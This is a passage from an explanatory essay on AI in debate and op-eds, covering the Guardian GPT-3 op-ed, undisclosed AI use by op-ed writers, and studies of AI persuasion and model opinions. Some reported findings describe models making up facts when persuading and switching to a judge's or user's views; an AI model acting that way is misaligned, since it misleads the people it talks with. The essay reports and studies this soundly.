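Several critics thought the editing had spoiled the exercise. Martin Robbins, a science writer quoted by The Next Web, compared it to pasting together lines from spam emails and "claiming the spammers composed Hamlet". Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, called it "an absolute joke" and said it would have been more interesting to see the eight essays. Leufer's complaint is harder to answer than Robbins's comparison, which is unfair to GPT-3. Nobody could assemble Hamlet from spam, but if the editors' note is accurate, they found usable sentences on the right subject in every essay.

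Charlie Beckett, a media professor who led a project on AI and journalism at the London School of Economics, had a more mixed view. He told Tobitt that the article was "a reasonable piece of journalism" and a good example of what text generation can do under human supervision. But he counted "more human than robot errors". He disliked the "scary robots" cliché in the headline, thought it odd that readers learned only at the end that people had written the prompts and edited the text, and wanted to see the raw material.

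Fontanella-Khan replied that the newspaper had followed its normal process, in which a writer sends a piece and editors bring out its most interesting arguments. She said that printing one essay would have lost the variety, since GPT-3's writing was cheeky in some places and earnest in others, and that printing all eight "would have seemed like just too much". An author at RMIT University in Australia, who had used GPT-2 to write song lyrics, agreed that editing GPT-3 was much like editing a person.

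This is a fair description of the work. Editors do cut and reorder what people write, often commission a piece with its argument already in mind, and usually write the headline. But Bailey pointed out that human contributors don't normally submit eight versions for an editor to cut up and paste together. They can also object to a change that distorts their meaning, and they have to answer for the argument once it is published. GPT-3 had no meaning for the editors to preserve, so they could choose whichever combination read best.

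More importantly, readers of a senator's op-ed mainly want the argument, and good editing makes it clearer. The Guardian's headline presented this op-ed as a demonstration of what a machine could write, so every improvement by an editor made it worse evidence of that. Fontanella-Khan described the published piece as "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be". That is a reasonable claim about the best passages, but it is much weaker than the headline's claim that "a robot wrote this entire article".

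The Guardian could also have shown the variety she cites in defence of the composite by printing one essay and linking to the other seven. Readers would then have seen the range of styles as well as the gibberish.

Crowd workers had rated Project Debater's speeches blind, but nobody rated the op-ed that way, and no audience voted on it. Its popularity was the closest thing to a result. Within three days people had shared it more than 46,000 times, and it had reached the website's ten most-read articles. Those figures don't distinguish interest in the argument from curiosity about the headline.

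### AI in opinion pages since 2020

The Guardian advertised GPT-3 as the author and played down the people involved. Opinion editors now more often face the opposite situation, where contributors use a language model and sign the result without mentioning it.

The largest count is in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran about 45,000 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The share flagged as partly or wholly AI-written rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.6%, compared with 0.7% for news articles in the same papers. Most writers of flagged pieces were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Pangram flagged less than 0.5% of pieces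 by veteran columnists.

Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but false alarms probably explain little of the rise. The program flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. At that rate, only three or four of the roughly 156 pieces it flagged in summer 2025 would be mistakes. A bigger limitation is that about 86% of those pieces mixed human and AI text, and the program doesn't show whether AI produced the argument or tidied the prose.

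Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven authors had disclosed using AI. The sample covered newspaper articles in general, so it doesn't give a rate for opinion pages, but the researchers also describe AI use in opinion pages as "almost completely undisclosed".

A smaller count from August 2026 suggests that AI text is now common among guest writers. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, checked 310 guest pieces that the same three newspapers had published over a month. Pangram labelled ten as AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written, or 16% in total. Russell and colleagues also counted staff columnists, who seldom use AI, so the two counts don't show that the rate has more than tripled since 2025.

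Albergotti's count followed an argument over a Wall Street Journal op-ed in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised the US Treasury secretary. *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* (Stein, 2026) reported that when a journalist asked about it, Druckenmiller replied "of course I used AI" and compared it to using a calculator. The Journal hadn't told readers, and *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reported that the paper didn't add a disclosure after he confirmed it. Paul Gigot, the paper's editorial page editor, said that what mattered was whether the piece reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. The Guardian's op-ed would fail that test, since the thesis came from the editors and GPT-3 had no standing to argue anything.

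Other newspapers have taken a stricter line, at least officially. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*, an article labelled as drafted by AI, Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, contacted opinion editors at 24 American papers, and none of those who replied would accept AI-written op-eds. But the Denver Post's editor said she was certain that her paper had unknowingly published AI text. Helen Jung of The Oregonian said it would be hard to fairly forbid ordinary contributors to polish their own writing with AI when newspapers already print op-eds that communications staff wrote for executives and officials. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, similarly treats ghostwriting as a precedent for hiding who wrote the words, but not as a good argument for continuing to do it.

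Bans on AI writing are difficult to enforce because a detector's score can't prove who wrote a particular piece. On 25 November 2026 The New York Times, which had banned contributors from using generative AI even to edit or rephrase their work, published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert. The detector Pangram estimated that AI had written over 70% of it. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpert denied using AI for that essay or for several others that Pangram flagged. Pangram rated an essay he wrote for the Times in 2012 as entirely human, which counts somewhat against him, though he says his style has changed. His drafts would be better evidence than either the score or his denial. Alpert asked whether writers are now expected to document their work in case they have to defend it.

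## What a controlled test can establish that a staged event cannot

Even if we know exactly how much of a text a machine wrote, we don't know how good the text is. A staged event can lead people to conclude that the system argues well, that its arguments change minds, and that its text states its own views. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own test. A barrister, for example, can argue well for a client she believes is guilty and still fail to persuade the jury.

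### Arguing well

A fair test of arguing needs many motions, preferably chosen by someone outside the team that built the system. Project Debater's scores, for example, depended heavily on how much newspapers had written about a topic. The testers need to decide in advance how many outputs to generate, then have either all of them or only the first judged, because we learn little about the other seven from the best of eight. The judges shouldn't know who wrote what. Human speeches should go through the same process, since a rating of 4 out of 5 means little until we know what people score.

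*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) is a good example of blinding. Evaluators read two debates on the same topic, such as whether love is restraint or unbridled expression. Each debate came from a different source, and the sources included human debaters, GPT-5.4 and several other systems. The researchers hid the sources, randomised the order and told evaluators not to guess whether a person or a machine had written either debate.

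In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had language models debate each other before an AI judge and found that the model speaking second in each round had a significant advantage. A fair test therefore has to swap the speaking order as well as the sides.

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, the most ambitious successor to Project Debater, built for American competitive policy debate. In a round of eight speeches with cross-examination, one team proposes a specific plan and the other attacks it. Debaters rely on "cards", long quotations from published sources, each with a citation and a one-line summary of what it is meant to prove.

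DeepDebater divides the work among teams of language model agents, each with a particular job. One team chooses a plan. Others look for evidence that a problem exists, that nobody is already solving it and that the plan would solve it. Further teams argue for the plan's advantages through chains of cause and effect. Within each team, agents search a database of more than 3 million cards from real tournaments, draft an argument and pass it to a reviewer agent. They repeat this until the reviewer approves the draft or they reach a set number of rounds. The opposing side works similarly, building counter-plans and arguments that the plan would cause some new harm. Agents writing later speeches receive the whole transcript so far.

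Roush and colleagues asked five experienced debate coaches to rate three of DeepDebater's arguments and three human-written ones on the same topic. The coaches did not know which were which. DeepDebater's arguments scored higher on quality (4.32 against 3.65 out of 5), factual accuracy and faithfulness to the quoted evidence. The researchers then ran 20 simulated debates against human-written opening cases, with Google's Gemini model as the judge, and DeepDebater won 85% of them.

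The coaches' ratings are encouraging, but they cover only six arguments. Even if the 20 debates were independent, 17 wins would be compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The opposing cases were written in advance, so the result doesn't show how the system would do against a live champion. An AI judge may also favor the kinds of arguments an AI debater tends to produce. Two other AI judges gave similar win rates, 80% and 83%, but they could share that bias. (The 83% can't come from one set of 20 verdicts, so it is either an average over repeated judgings or an error.) Nobody measured whether DeepDebater changed a listener's mind, despite the word "superpersuasive" in the paper's title.

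### Changing minds

To measure persuasion, researchers have to ask people's opinions before and after. That isn't enough by itself, because answers can shift for reasons unrelated to the speaker. People may think harder the second time, or want to please the organisers. A control group deals with much of this. The experimenter randomly assigns some people to hear the argument and others to do something comparable but irrelevant, such as chatting about a neutral topic. The two groups then start out alike on average, and the effect of the argument is

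average agreement afterwards (argument group) − average agreement afterwards (control group).

Experimenters compare a machine with a person by adding a third group that hears a person argue the same position. IBM could have tried this in San Francisco by sending a random half of the audience to hear a human defend preschool subsidies against Natarajan. But with 416 voters split in two, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of up to about nine points between the halves. Experimenters usually recruit far more people for this reason.

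For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people for short online debates. They randomly assigned each person an opponent (GPT-4 or another participant), one of 30 topics and a side to argue. In half of the conditions, the opponent received personal details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation.

Debating GPT-4 when it had those personal details raised people's odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards by 81.2%, compared with debating another person. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Without the personal details, the increase was only 21.9%, and the uncertainty range included zero.

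GPT-4 with personal details beat people, but the experiment can't establish that the details were the reason. The original paper concluded that they were, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The p-value for the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the details was 0.07, not 0.04, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants also had to argue a side themselves, which in most conditions pushed their opinions towards that side. Every condition involved a debate, so the results compare GPT-4 with human opponents, not with having no debate.

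Hiding the opponent's identity didn't fully work either. About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Blind tests of arguing have the same problem, because judges may recognise a machine's style without a label.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments that did include a control group. The studies covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, and 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points further than the control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points further.

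Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation, which is closer to hearing a recited speech or reading an op-ed. A message from GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them 3.6 points more. So the one-way format of the Oxford speeches and the Guardian article probably wasn't the most persuasive way to use a language model.

The experiments also found that the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An automated checker, validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' 466,769 factual claims as accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for information, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced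 more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that packs in as many facts as possible may get more of them wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Members of the public then chatted by text with a debater, another human persuader or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

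| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI averaged 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

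So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say, and a stage debate with equal speaking times would remove much of that advantage. The study also covered only typed conversations between strangers, so it doesn't show who would win a spoken debate in front of an audience. Still, many people use these systems through typed conversation, where no one has to limit how much the AI says.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Votes taken just before and after a debate would not show this decline.

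Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that one had learned a lot. This is a good reason to be cautious about the San Francisco audience's judgment that Project Debater had better enriched their knowledge.

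### Holding an opinion

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For a speech in favour of a motion, the relevant ratio is

P(speech in favour | the model holds that view) ÷ P(speech in favour | it doesn't).

A capable model told to argue for a motion will almost certainly do so whether or not it holds that opinion, so the speech is practically no evidence of its opinion. Researchers sometimes write the obligation into the prompt. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tells its AI debaters that they are "not allowed to concede or abandon" their assigned statement. The Oxford speeches for and against each motion came from the same kind of assignment.

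If a model argues better for the side it would choose anyway, the quality of its speech could reveal its leaning. Carro and colleagues tested something close to this. They repeatedly asked four models to choose a side on various moral and political questions, then had the models argue both sides. The models won more often when arguing for the side they had chosen, but another AI that compared the arguments directly rated those for the opposite side as better. Because these results conflict, an audience would have trouble inferring a model's opinion from how well it argues.

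Letting the model pick its side doesn't solve the problem either. In the same experiments, models given a description of a judge with opposing views tended to choose the judge's side over their own earlier answer.

A better approach is to ask a neutral question many times. Suppose we ask a model whether AI will ever be ethical, in 50 different wordings, half of them phrased so that "yes" means agreeing with the Oxford motion and half so that it means disagreeing. These results are invented:

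| | Agrees with the motion | Disagrees | Chance of a split at least this uneven if each answer were a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 26 | 24 | 89% |
| Model B | 48 | 2 | About 1 in 440 billion |

Model A's answers show no sign of a leaning, so a newspaper that asked it once could have published either headline. Model B clearly leans towards the motion, at least across these wordings.

Even the 26–24 split is ambiguous. The model might answer at random each time, or it might reliably agree under 26 wordings and reliably disagree under the other 24. Running each wording several times would show which. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separates random variation from the effect of wording by running identical prompts five times and also varying politically loaded terms. Across ten models, the loaded terms shifted stated positions in the direction they favoured, more in multiple-choice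 answers than in free text.

The question also has to be neutral. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that adding a short tag to the end of an otherwise identical sentence could raise agreement in all 45 models tested, by an average of 19.6 points. Nearly all the models went along with a user who sounded tentative, though newer ones resisted a user who sounded confident.

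### Do models give the same answer twice?

Early research suggested that many models would look more like Model A. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models' answers to a popular political questionnaire changed when researchers paraphrased the questions or stopped forcing the models to choose from a list. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warned that surveys of models' cultural values often lack basic checks on whether the results would hold under a different survey design.

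Model size seems to affect consistency. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on real parliamentary motions and found that smaller models sometimes switched sides after a paraphrase, while larger ones rarely did. But among the small open models in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), consistency across prompts was often below 50% and didn't reliably improve with size.

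Some models give very stable answers. *MillStone* (2025) repeatedly asked models whether the US penny should stay in circulation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered yes in every trial, while seven other models overwhelmingly answered no. A journalist who interviewed only one of these models could easily have reported that "AI" had a firm view on the penny.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues make the strongest case that models have coherent preferences. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, varying the order of the options. They looked for cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The rate was below 1% in the largest models, and larger models were also more consistent when the same comparison was framed differently.

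*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) replied with a harder test. If a model prefers saving one forest to building a museum, it should be at least as likely to choose saving two forests over the museum. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each a little more desirable than the last, and compared every step with 30 outside alternatives. On average, models kept the whole ladder in order in only 59.5% of these comparisons. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, did so in 80.1%.

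This is a strict standard, because a single small dip counts as a failure. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction, and when the models compared the steps of a ladder with each other, they ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. So the two papers are compatible. Newer models have real leanings, but those leanings don't yet form a fully consistent ranking. Ajayi and colleagues also found that letting GPT-5.4 models reason before answering improved consistency more than using a bigger model did.

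GLM-4.5 Base scored lowest, at 10.1%. It was the only model in the test trained only to predict the next word, so it is the closest in type to Megatron-11b, the model the Oxford organisers probably used, although it is far newer. If Megatron-11b was similarly inconsistent, the Oxford speeches may not have reflected any stable view.

Current models can still be unstable on particular subjects. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found stable positions in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. On disputes between countries with different languages, positions reversed between the two languages 36.7% of the time. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing an English political questionnaire moved four models' economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points. So even if a model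 has a stable answer about the penny, we can't assume it has one to the Oxford motion.

### Where a stable answer comes from

If a real model did split 48–2, its developers could have trained it to answer that way. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave a psychological survey to Llama 3.1 70B before and after Meta trained it to be an assistant. Its answers about whether the world is good and safe were within the normal human range before that training and significantly bleaker afterwards. A stable answer may therefore be better evidence of a company's training choices than of any conclusion the model reached. It could still be an opinion, since people also get many of their views from their upbringing.

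A model could also be playing a role consistently. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model represented a statement as true. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on this internal measure, while some deeper forms of training did shift it. So two models could consistently give the same answer but differ in whether they internally represent it as true.

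Probes might eventually help to tell these cases apart, but they may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. They also work best on plain facts, and whether AI will ever be ethical isn't one. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" only for whatever helps to predict a model's behaviour. By that definition, Model B believes the motion. Whether it holds an opinion in the sense that a person does is a philosophical question that more repetitions of the test wouldn't settle.

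### What staged events are good for

Public demonstrations have some advantages over experiments. They can start a discussion among people who would never read a paper, and they let an audience respond to a system directly by laughing, objecting and asking questions. The experiments on persuasion relied largely on paid volunteers, who may be more willing than most people to discuss politics with a stranger for 14 minutes.

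An event can also show that a format is feasible. Before 2018 it wasn't obvious that a machine could take part in a live public debate, and one debate was enough to show that it could. Roush and colleagues criticise Project Debater's simplified format, which they think IBM designed partly for spectacle, but they also call the system "a landmark achievement". They designed DeepDebater as a show too, with animated speakers, motions chosen by the audience and volunteers who can take over a speech. Because they released the code and the generated transcripts, people can check much more of DeepDebater than of the Oxford event.

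Other organisers could easily do the same, and they could let the audience draw the motion from a hat. This would make it harder to pick a motion that suits the machine, though the event still wouldn't be an experiment.

One good speech on stage proves that a system can produce a good speech, but a bad one doesn't prove that it can't, because the cause may be an unlucky sample or a poor prompt. Even a fair test of a 2021 model would measure only that model, so the Oxford event is no evidence about the limits of models in 2026, which have already out-persuaded world-champion debaters in text.
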